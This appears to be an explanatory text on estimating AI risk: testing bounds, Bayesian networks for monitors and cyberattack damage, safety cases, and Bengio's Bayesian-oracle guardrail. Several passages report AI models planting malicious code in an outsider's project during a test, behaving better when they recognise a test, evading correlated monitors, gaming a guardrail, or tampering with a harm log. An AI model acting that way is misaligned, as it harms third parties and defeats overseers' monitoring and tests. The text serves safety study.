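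Testers can allow for this if they can bound how much the mix of inputs will change. If no input is more than K times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in testing, because each failing input contributes at most K times as much. The upper bound on the failure rate in use is then 3K/n. With K = 100, three million clean trials support a bound of one in 10,000. In the example, requests for the old file system became 10,000 times as common, so the tester would have needed a K of at least 10,000, which raises the bound to at least 1%.

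No reasonable value of K accounts for people who deliberately search for failures. An attacker who finds one prompt that works will reuse it and publish it, so an input that was almost impossible in testing quickly becomes common. Attackers also don't need a reliable prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. For example, if the failure rate is one in 100,000, a program that makes 300,000 attempts will probably succeed at least once. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, but their experiments did not cover this.

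### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 99% of its tests and never fails those. Only the remaining 1% show how it behaves in use, so three million clean trials count as only 30,000, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record is compatible with any failure rate in use.

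Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem when they investigated an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. To see how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% of runs or less, and one of them, Opus 5.5, never did.

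The newer models may well be better behaved, but they also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). Even without this problem, the clean result for Opus 5.5 would not support a limit below about 3%, if each of the 100 scenarios counts as one trial.

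Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may attack if it classifies its surroundings as simulated and therefore predicts that nobody will get hurt. In 89% of runs, the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and the model tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether it would have acted differently on the real internet. Testers can't correct for test recognition with a safety margin unless they know how strongly it affects the model's behavior.

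Wu and Hilton suggest a way around the problem in principle. Testers could define a source of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might meet in real use, including any clues that would convince it that it is no longer being tested. They would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe under that source. K in the earlier formula would be finite but enormous. If K were a trillion, testers would have to show a failure rate below 10^-18 to guarantee a rate below one in a million in use. Current methods struggle to estimate probabilities of 10^-9, even with single tokens and tiny models.

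### Getting the bound back

The most direct remedy is to take the trials from real use. A developer can release a model to a limited group, pick logged sessions at random and have each one judged. The 3/n rule then applies to those users during that period, with the correction for failures that the judge misses. It stops applying when the model is updated, gains new tools or attracts different users. Because any failures affect real people before they are judged, this approach suits harms that someone can notice and repair. For irreversible harms, testers have to replay real tasks in a closed environment, and the bound then depends on the model being unable to distinguish the replays from real use.

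The trials also have to involve the same kind of task as real use. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident after adding up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. When asked directly, the model answered more often that an attack would harm a real person as more of this information was added. But it continued the attack every time it resumed the task, so a test consisting only of questions would have missed this behavior.

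Developers can judge real sessions at scale, but imperfectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. Dividing 3 by 481 million would not give a valid bound on the failure rate, because many of the transcripts came from training and testing, not from a random sample of customers' use. Even if the four known incidents were typical, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such cases.

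A failure is informative even when the i.i.d. premise is in doubt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. Concluding that the model can do this requires no assumption about sampling. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation.

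Tests that find no failures support weaker conclusions, but they can still rule out common failures under the tested conditions. They best support a numerical limit on the failure rate when a component is narrow and testers can reproduce its inputs exactly. For example, Ana can take 3,000 random deletion requests from last month's log and run them through the small network that scores their risk. The network receives only three numbers per request, so a replayed request is identical to the original. If it scores all 3,000 acceptably, she can put its failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only while her requests resemble last month's, so it would no longer hold if she started using the scratch folder for something else.

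## Bayesian networks as models of risk

Testing can't measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened, such as a wave of cyberattacks that use an AI model nobody has built yet. Engineers can instead estimate the chance of each event that would lead to it, then combine those estimates. A Bayesian network is a standard way to organise that calculation.

A Bayesian network consists of variables, which represent uncertain facts, and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y, and the arrows may not form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

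Suppose that Ana adds two monitors to her agent. Each is a program that reads every action the agent proposes and raises an alarm if the action looks harmful. A network for this has three variables and two arrows:

```
harmful action → alarm A
harmful action → alarm B
```

According to its tables, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and each monitor raises an alarm for 99% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

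> P(x1, …, xn) = ∏ P(xi | parents of xi)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", and the vertical bar means "given". For example, the chance that the next action is harmful and sets off alarm A but not alarm B is 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about one in 100,000.

This formula greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. A full list for 20 yes-or-no variables would need more than a million numbers, but if no variable has more than two parents, 80 are enough. The network needs fewer numbers because it leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. Ana's network has no arrow between the two alarms, so it assumes that once she knows whether an action is harmful, she learns nothing more about one alarm from hearing the other.

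### From an alarm to a probability

The tables give the chance of an alarm when an action is harmful, but Ana needs the chance that an action is harmful when she hears an alarm. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

> P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, here that the action is harmful, and E is the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before Ana takes the evidence into account, and the posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards.

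Of a million actions, 1,000 are harmful, and alarm A sounds for 990 of them. It also sounds for 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless actions. The posterior is therefore 990 out of 20,970, or about 4.7%. Most alarms are false, even though the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions, because harmful actions are rare. If both alarms sound, the posterior rises to about 71%.

If the graph and the tables are right, exact inference like this gives the right probability for any variable, whatever Ana has observed about the others. This is because the formula fixes the probability of every complete set of values, and every other probability follows from those by addition and division. The guarantee covers only the calculation, not whether Ana's monitors really catch 99% of harmful actions.

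Exact inference can also take too long. It is NP-hard in general because Bayesian networks, like neural networks, can encode logic puzzles. If a coin flip sets each unknown in a puzzle, the puzzle has a solution exactly when the probability that all its requirements hold is above zero. Exact inference is therefore at least as hard as verifying a neural network, which is NP-complete.

Exact inference is much easier on many practical networks than in the worst case. A common method, variable elimination, removes one variable at a time by summing over its possible values. On a chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, this takes about 1,000 small steps. The intermediate tables can grow exponentially on a densely connected graph, so people often use random sampling instead, which gives an approximate answer.

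### Two monitors with a shared weakness

Each of Ana's monitors misses 1% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same harmful action 0.01% of the time.

But perhaps 1% of harmful actions use an obscure scripting language that neither monitor reads well, and each monitor misses half of those. For its overall miss rate to stay at 1%, each monitor must miss about 0.505% of the remaining harmful actions:

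> 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.00505 ≈ 0.01

If the misses are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both monitors miss a harmful action is:

> 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.00505² ≈ 0.0025

| | Independent monitors | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A misses | 1% | 1% |
| Monitor B misses | 1% | 1% |
| Both miss | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Double misses per million harmful actions | 100 | about 2,500 |

Both monitors now miss the same action about 25 times as often. Half of monitor A's misses involve the obscure language, so by Bayes' rule, learning that A missed an action raises the probability that it involves that language from 1% to 50%. Monitor B then has about a 25% chance of missing it too.

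Ana can't detect this by testing each monitor alone, because each misses 1% in both cases. She would have to run both monitors on the same actions. With 1,000 harmful actions, she would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one that both monitors miss, compared with 10% if the monitors were independent. But this works only if her test actions use the obscure language as often as real ones do. If she wrote them all in common languages, each monitor would seem to miss only 0.5%, and she would probably see no action that both miss. An agent that always used the obscure language would get a quarter of its harmful actions past both monitors.

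Once Ana knows about the language, she can add it to the network as a variable with an arrow to each alarm. If she doesn't know how the monitors' errors are related, she can guarantee only the 1% figure for a single monitor.

A middle course is to put ranges in the tables instead of single numbers. This makes the network a credal network, and inference gives upper and lower limits on a probability. If Ana knows only that each monitor misses between 20% and 80% of harmful actions in the obscure language, and that the two rates are equal, the chance of a double miss lies between about 0.05% and 0.64%. The upper limit is almost 14 times the lower one, but it is still better than 1%.

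### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

The largest published set of such models for AI misuse is probably that of Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built nine networks for attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. Each network calculates the damage in an average year:

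> damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Another variable represents the AI system's skill, measured by the hardest task it can complete on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Arrows lead from the skill variable to the factors that AI might change, so users can enter a future system's score and see the estimated damage.

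The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances that its steps succeed. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and taking data out. They assumed that an attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimated the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. Conditioning on only the previous step is enough if an attack stops at its first failure, because an attacker who reaches the fifth step must have completed the first four.

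Experts have to take the condition seriously, however, because attacks have hidden causes too. For example, each step of a ten-step attack might succeed 95% of the time against poorly defended companies and 65% of the time against well-defended ones. If half the companies are of each kind, the average for a step is 80%, and an expert who gave that figure for every step would put the attack's chance of success at about 11% (0.8 to the power 10). The true chance is about 31%, almost three times as high, because attackers succeed about 60% of the time at the poorly defended companies and nearly always fail at the others. The correct probabilities rise from step to step, because each success makes it more likely that the company is poorly defended.

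For cases where an attacker can use either of two techniques, Murray and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the techniques succeed independently. If each works half the time, independence means that at least one works 75% of the time. But if the same defence stops both, so that they succeed or fail together, the figure is 50%.

### Where the tables come from

Murray and colleagues took their numbers for a world without useful AI assistance from police and government agencies, security companies, news reports and case studies. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The data have large gaps because attackers rarely publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and undetected attacks go unreported.

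No historical data exist for the effects of future AI, so these numbers had to come from judgement. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, in which criminals use ransomware to lock a small company's files and demand payment. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of the scenario's ten factors at each of five levels of AI skill. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons and made a second round of estimates. The process takes weeks or months for one scenario.

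To cover all nine scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the AI system's skill. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 1. Some experts also seem to have misjudged their own uncertainty. If they had all started from the same information, those far from the group's average should have given wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently by overlooking the latter.

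Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Such errors multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were all 70% too low, the estimate of annual damage would be 37 times too low. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted an increase in damage that was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's, and nobody knows which prediction is closer to the truth.

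### How much the results depend on the estimates

When the models used Claude's estimates, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers.

The fall may also be partly an artefact of how Claude expressed uncertainty. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the tables for attackers without AI, and an average that depends on rare, huge losses is very sensitive to how estimators describe the extremes. Suppose an attack normally costs $1 million but has a 1% chance of costing $200 million, which makes the average about $3 million. If an estimator describes the cost with AI as "$1 million, give or take 20%", the average falls by two thirds,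 although the typical attack costs the same as before.

Claude's estimates also sometimes implied that a more capable AI system would do less damage, although it had been told that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts' estimates of total damage always rose with the system's capability, perhaps because the experts saw all the tasks side by side.

Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on any one of them would leave most of that uncertainty. The factor that AI changed most varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

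The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It argues for publishing them because they let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with a verdict such as "high risk". This is a good reason to build the models. A critic who thinks the ransomware estimate is too high can say which of the ten factors is wrong and recalculate the total. But the output is still a degree of belief, and exact inference does not improve the experts' guesses.

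### Confidence in a safety argument

Similar arithmetic applies to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to make cyberattacks seriously worse. One fragment of the argument has seven components, all of which must hold, and the paper calculates that a developer would have to be 99.3% sure of each one to be 95% sure of the conclusion.

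They reached this figure both by multiplying the seven probabilities, which assumes the components are independent, and by adding seven doubts of 0.7% each, which does not require independence.

A complete safety case has many more components. With 100 independent components, a developer would need to be 99.95% sure of each. Barrett and colleagues expect that even 99.3% would be very hard to reach, particularly for claims about the future.

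Shared causes can reduce this problem. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the seven components and the doubts are independent, confidence in the conclusion is only 70%. If all seven doubts come down to one question, such as whether the testers managed to bring out the model's full abilities, confidence stays at 95%. The argument fails if any component fails, so it is more likely to hold when the components tend to fail together. Shared causes had the opposite effect on Ana's monitors, because only one monitor has to work and a shared weakness makes both more likely to fail at once.

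Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers might gain confidence in a claim by supporting it with several different arguments. The arguments would work like Ana's monitors, so they would add little if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

They also proposed using language models as the panel of experts who supply the probabilities, because others could then repeat the process and inspect the reasoning. That would make the numbers reproducible but not necessarily accurate. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this may only be because five roles played by one model are less diverse than nine people.

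A developer can use even rough numbers to decide which doubts to investigate first. If there is a 10% doubt about one component and a 0.5% doubt about each of the other six, more evidence for those six would hardly change the conclusion.

### AI systems that reason with a Bayesian network

In the networks described so far, people model AI systems and their users. An error in such a network makes the risk estimate wrong but doesn't change how the AI system behaves. An AI system could also use a Bayesian network for its own reasoning. The network's tables would hold the system's beliefs, and the system would choose actions by calculating their likely results. For example, Ana's agent could have a variable called "file still needed" and delete a file only when the probability that it was still needed was below 1%.

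Such a system might seem safer because people could read it. If the agent deleted the wrong file, Ana could find the table entry that led to the mistake and correct that entry. Neural networks have no such entries to look up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, complains in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody knows what is going on inside the networks' "giant inscrutable matrices". Others have since argued that researchers should build advanced AI from parts that are easier to understand.

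In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) objects that the labels make a Bayesian network look more readable than it is. A textbook example has variables called "season", "rain", "sprinkler", "wet" and "slippery". Replacing these names with random strings would not change the network's answers, but a reader would then have to work out what each variable represented. Researchers face the same task when they try to find out what a neuron in a neural network responds to.

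A label can also be wrong. Suppose the agent learns the table for "file still needed" from Ana's past deletions, and she has mostly deleted files that she hadn't opened for months. The variable may then measure whether she has opened the file recently. It would give a low probability that she still needs her tax records, which she opens once a year. Wentworth argues that neural networks are less misleading in this respect, because nobody thinks they understand an unlabelled neuron.

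*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) makes the related argument that models are hard to read mainly because of what they have learned, not because they are made of matrices. Any system that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 must represent an enormous number of facts about the world, so it will be hard to read in any format. 1a3orn also argues that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units, since every intelligent animal has them and decades of work on hand-designed alternatives produced nothing comparable. This is good evidence about what works, but it doesn't show that every part of such a system has to be as hard to read as today's networks. For example, neural networks often store several concepts in the same neurons, which makes them harder to read than their subject matter requires.

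Both sides understate how much a model's size affects whether people can understand it. In a reply to Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, compares two models that solve the same problem. If one has 5 unlabelled numbers and the other has 5,000, the smaller one is easier to understand. If one has a trillion and the other a quadrillion, people can't understand either. Byrnes expects that a Bayesian network capable of general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled variables and connections, learned from data.

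Even with a network of that size, the designers would know what kind of calculation it was performing, whereas researchers who study a neural network have to discover that first. If the Bayesian network used exact inference, its designers could also be sure that its conclusions followed from its tables, though exact inference would often be impractical at that scale. But a safety check would need the probability that someone gets hurt, and nobody would know which of the billions of variables to query. Translating between such a network and one that people understand is a separate research problem.

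Part of the disagreement is about what "readable" means. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that simple linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not, and pointed out that people rarely define "interpretable". A Bayesian network makes the steps of a calculation easy to follow, but someone can follow every step without knowing what the quantities represent.

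A readable learning algorithm doesn't solve this either. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) questions the hope that an elegant algorithm for intelligence would ensure safety. Programmers can't write down every fact that a general AI system needs, so it has to learn most of its knowledge. The procedure that trains a neural network is also fairly short and easy to read, but it produces billions of numbers that aren't easy to read.

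Naming and checking every variable by hand would be very slow for a large network. The experts in the ransomware study needed weeks to supply 50 estimates each for ten factors. At five estimates per factor, a network with a million factors would require five million estimates from each expert. AI systems could do most of this work, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the AI systems' labels and numbers.

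The argument from readability is therefore sound for small networks whose variables people have chosen and checked, such as one with a dozen variables that decides which files Ana's agent may delete. Even then, Ana can't tell whether the label "file still needed" is accurate just by reading it. She would have to compare the variable's probabilities with her own judgement on randomly chosen files, as she would when testing a neural network.

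## Bayesian upper bounds on the chance of harm

A Bayesian network gives correct probabilities only if its graph and tables are correct. A system that doesn't know which model of the world is correct can keep many models and reweight them as data arrives. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked whether such a system can put an upper limit on the chance that an action does harm without learning for certain which model is true.

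Bengio and colleagues want to use this limit in a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the chance of harm is too high. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the weighted collection of models is the world model and the guardrail is the verifier. They call each model in the collection a theory.

### A committee of advisers

They introduce the idea with a committee of wise advisers. Each adviser has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One adviser has the correct theory, but nobody knows which.

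Suppose a committee of 100 advisers has to judge a proposed action. Ninety-nine of them predict no harm and one predicts a 90% chance of harm. The average is 0.9%, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 1% would let this one through. If the dissenter has the correct theory, the true chance is 90%. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate avoids this mistake, because the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct adviser's.

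If a guardrail uses many theories, at least one will predict harm from almost any action. But theories differ in how well they fit the data, so the guardrail can give less weight to those that fit badly. Each theory's weight is its posterior, which is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data. It is hard to discount implausible theories without discounting the true one too much.

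### When the data come from an unchanging source

The easier case is i.i.d. data. If the system has a list of distinct theories, and the true one is on the list with a prior above zero, then the true theory's posterior approaches 1 as data accumulate, with probability 1 (Proposition 3.1 in the paper). From some point on, the true theory is also the most probable one on the list.

This happens because each observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that observation, and on average the logarithm of the odds shifts in favour of the true theory. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a rival theory predicts 50%, 1,000 tosses typically multiply the odds in favour of the true theory by about 500 million.

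For the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues define a cautious but plausible theory. It is the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted chance of harm:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0045 |
| C | 0.01 | 30% | 0.0030 |

Here the cautious theory is B, so the guardrail would act as if the chance of harm were 5%. By Proposition 3.3, after enough data, the cautious theory's estimate is at least as high as the true chance. To prove this, let the cautious theory have posterior w and predicted chance of harm h, and let the true theory have w* and h*. By the definition of the cautious theory, w × h is at least w* × h*. After enough data, w* is at least as large as w, so h must be at least as large as h*.

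"Enough data" is a serious qualification. If C in the table were true, the real chance of harm would be 30%, six times the guardrail's figure. The proposition guarantees that this kind of error eventually stops, but not when, and the user cannot tell whether it has stopped. Bengio and colleagues note that extra assumptions about the theories can give a rate of convergence. They also consider i.i.d. data unrealistic, and an agent's own actions change what it observes next.

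### A floor under the true theory

Their more useful result does not need i.i.d. data. If the true theory is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

> posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior, at every moment

To see why, let W be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, so that W rises when the data make the true theory look less likely. Suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory gives it a 90% chance of heads, and both theories have a prior of 0.5. W starts at 2. After heads, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.357 and W rises to 2.8. After tails, the posterior rises to 0.833 and W falls to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, and W's average after the flip is 2, the same as before. The same calculation shows that W never rises on average, for any list of theories and any history, provided that the true theory generates the data.

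Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. Nobody can expect to profit from a share whose price doesn't rise on average. But if W had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and make an average profit. The chance is therefore at most 5%, which is an instance of Ville's inequality. W reaches 20 times its starting value exactly when the posterior falls to a twentieth of the prior.

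The guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so it doesn't weaken as the data accumulate. No tighter guarantee holds in general. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a 5% chance, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. That observation occurs in 5% of cases. When it does, the odds in favour of the truth fall by a factor of 20, and later data can't restore them because both theories predict those data equally well.

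The floor on the true theory's posterior lets us use the system's average prediction to limit the true chance of harm. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives a floor of 0.0005. The system's average predicted harm is the sum, over all theories, of each theory's posterior times the chance of harm it predicts. The true theory contributes at least 0.0005 times the true chance of harm, and its contribution can't exceed the whole sum. If the average is one in a million, the true chance is therefore at most 0.000001 / 0.0005, or 0.002. The paper's formula uses the largest product in the sum instead of the total, so its limit is at least as tight.

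The prior matters a great deal. With the same δ and the same average prediction of one in a million, the limits are:

| Prior of the true theory | Floor | Limit on the true chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 20% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000005 | None (the formula gives 200%) |

A common choice of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, would then have a prior of roughly 10^-30. The upper bound on the chance of harm would fall below 100% only if the system's average predicted harm were under about 4 × 10^-32. A theory that described how an AI system's actions affect people would be far longer than a dozen characters.

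Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter rule that avoids the division. It ranks the theories by posterior and shortlists each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at every moment. The highest estimate from any shortlisted theory is then a valid limit on the chance of harm.

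Suppose there are only two theories. The first has a posterior of 0.0004 and predicts certain harm, and the second predicts none. With a floor of 0.0005, the averaging rule gives a limit of 80%. The shortlist rule, with α just below 0.0005, drops the first theory and gives a limit of zero. If the first theory had a posterior of 0.001 instead, it would stay on the shortlist and would be enough to block the action.

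### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every pull. It chooses arms partly at random, favoring those it expects to pay well.

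The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at roughly the average payout of the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, as the researchers intended. An explosion, which they count as a death, ends the episode, and otherwise the agent gets at most 25 pulls. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a threshold C, and the episode ends if it forbids them all. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes:

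| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the hidden list | Almost none for small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average of all theories at larger C |
| Uses the average of all theories | None for small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the hidden list at larger C |
| Shortlist with α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | Higher, until early deaths reduce it |
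| Shortlist with α near 0 | Few, because it rejects almost every arm | Low |
| Cautious theory from the i.i.d. case | Few | Low |

A loose threshold is unsafe even when the risks are known exactly, because a 10% risk of harm on every pull gives about a 93% chance of at least one harm over 25 pulls.

The experiment also shows how much caution the guarantee requires. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. But when α is near zero, the guardrail hardly lets the agent act. With larger values of α, the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

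### Testing the premises

Both results depend on realizability, the assumption that the system gives the true theory a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories: that the chance of heads is 60%, or that it is 40%. The system will become almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keep switching forever.

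If the data are i.i.d. and a single theory is closest to the truth, the posterior settles on that theory. "Closest" here means best at predicting the data, so the theory may still be wrong about harm. Suppose Ana's guardrail learns from 10,000 ordinary deletions, and none of its theories includes links between folders. The best theory could predict ordinary deletions almost perfectly and still be wrong about every deletion that follows a link.

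*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models, argues that the premise makes the guarantee circular. To confirm that the true theory is on the list, people would have to confirm that the system's world model is adequate, which is what they wanted the guarantee for. This overstates the problem, because the list only has to contain the truth and nobody has to know which entry it is. A longer list makes realizability more plausible but weakens the guarantee. A list of every possible computer program would include the truth about any world that a computer could simulate, but the true theory's prior would be so small that the limit on harm would be useless.

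The theorems also require a countable set of theories, meaning one that could be written as a numbered list, even an endless one. A set with one theory for every possible bias of a coin is too large for such a list. If the prior is spread evenly over those biases, each exact value has a prior probability of zero, so the floor is zero too. Rounding the bias to three decimal places gives 1,001 theories, but the true bias will probably lie between two of them. Statisticians have proved that the posterior concentrates around the truth in many continuous families, but the harm bounds do not use those results.

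The posterior is also hard to compute. Exact calculation was easy for 1,024 theories but is out of reach for anything like a model of the world, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior. With a floor of 0.0005, the averaging rule multiplies any error in the network's estimate by 2,000. If the network estimates an average harm of one in a million and the correct figure is one in a thousand, the calculated limit will be 0.2% when the correct calculation gives no limit. An agent might also learn which actions the network misjudges and propose those, a risk that the paper lists as an open problem. Matt MacDermott, one of its authors, agrees with critics that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. He describes the goal as a safety case that includes proofs, not a formal proof of safety.

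Finally, the harm variable has to represent actual harm. The system learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. For example, one theory is that the variable is 1 when a deletion destroys something Ana needs, and another is that it is 1 when her log reports such a loss. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the log ever misses a loss, the data will favour the theory about the log.

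The shortlist offers partial protection. With a low enough α, both theories probably stay on it until the log first fails. If the true theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This doesn't help if the log fails by accident. The guardrail also still needs a trustworthy source of information about harm, which the paper leaves to future work.

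Even when every premise holds, the guardrail may block too many harmless actions to be useful. For example, the theory that deletions are harmless until 1 January 2027 and disastrous afterwards fits every log from 2026 as well as the true theory does. Until that date, only a low prior can keep it off the shortlist. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions, but they give no limit on how much harmless activity the guardrail would block.

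### A predictor that learns who said what

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural network research, leads the scientific work at LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build the missing oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI as a safer alternative to general-purpose agents. In July 2026, LawZero released a formal argument for the design's central component in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

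Developers train current models to imitate human writing, which may also teach them human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this gives a model a stake in the effects of its answers and leads to flattery and unintended goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of available actions, pursuit of goals, and intelligence. Its proposed design restricts actions and goals but not intelligence.

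The Scientist AI predictor estimates how likely y is given x. Before training, software labels every statement in the data by its source. It records most statements as claims, with the speaker, place and date, and treats only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The data record that the company said this but leave open whether the product is safe.

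During training, the predictor has to explain these records. Whenever someone asserts a claim, one possible explanation must be that the claim is true. Suppose fifty websites state that a tablet cures baldness. The predictor has to weigh the probability that the tablet works against other explanations, such as that all fifty websites sell it. People can later ask the predictor whether the tablet works, instead of what a person would say about it. So far the labelling software exists only as a list of requirements.

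The training target is the Bayesian posterior over all such statements, given the labelled data and a broad prior that favours short explanations. The training objective reaches zero only when the predictor matches that posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers approximate this posterior and do not depend on the effects those answers will have, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

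To achieve this, they require training to be consequence-invariant, so that it never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Even rewarding accurate forecasts of future events would break this rule. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a predictor with that reward could gain by making the world easier to predict, for example by giving answers that lead people to kill one another.

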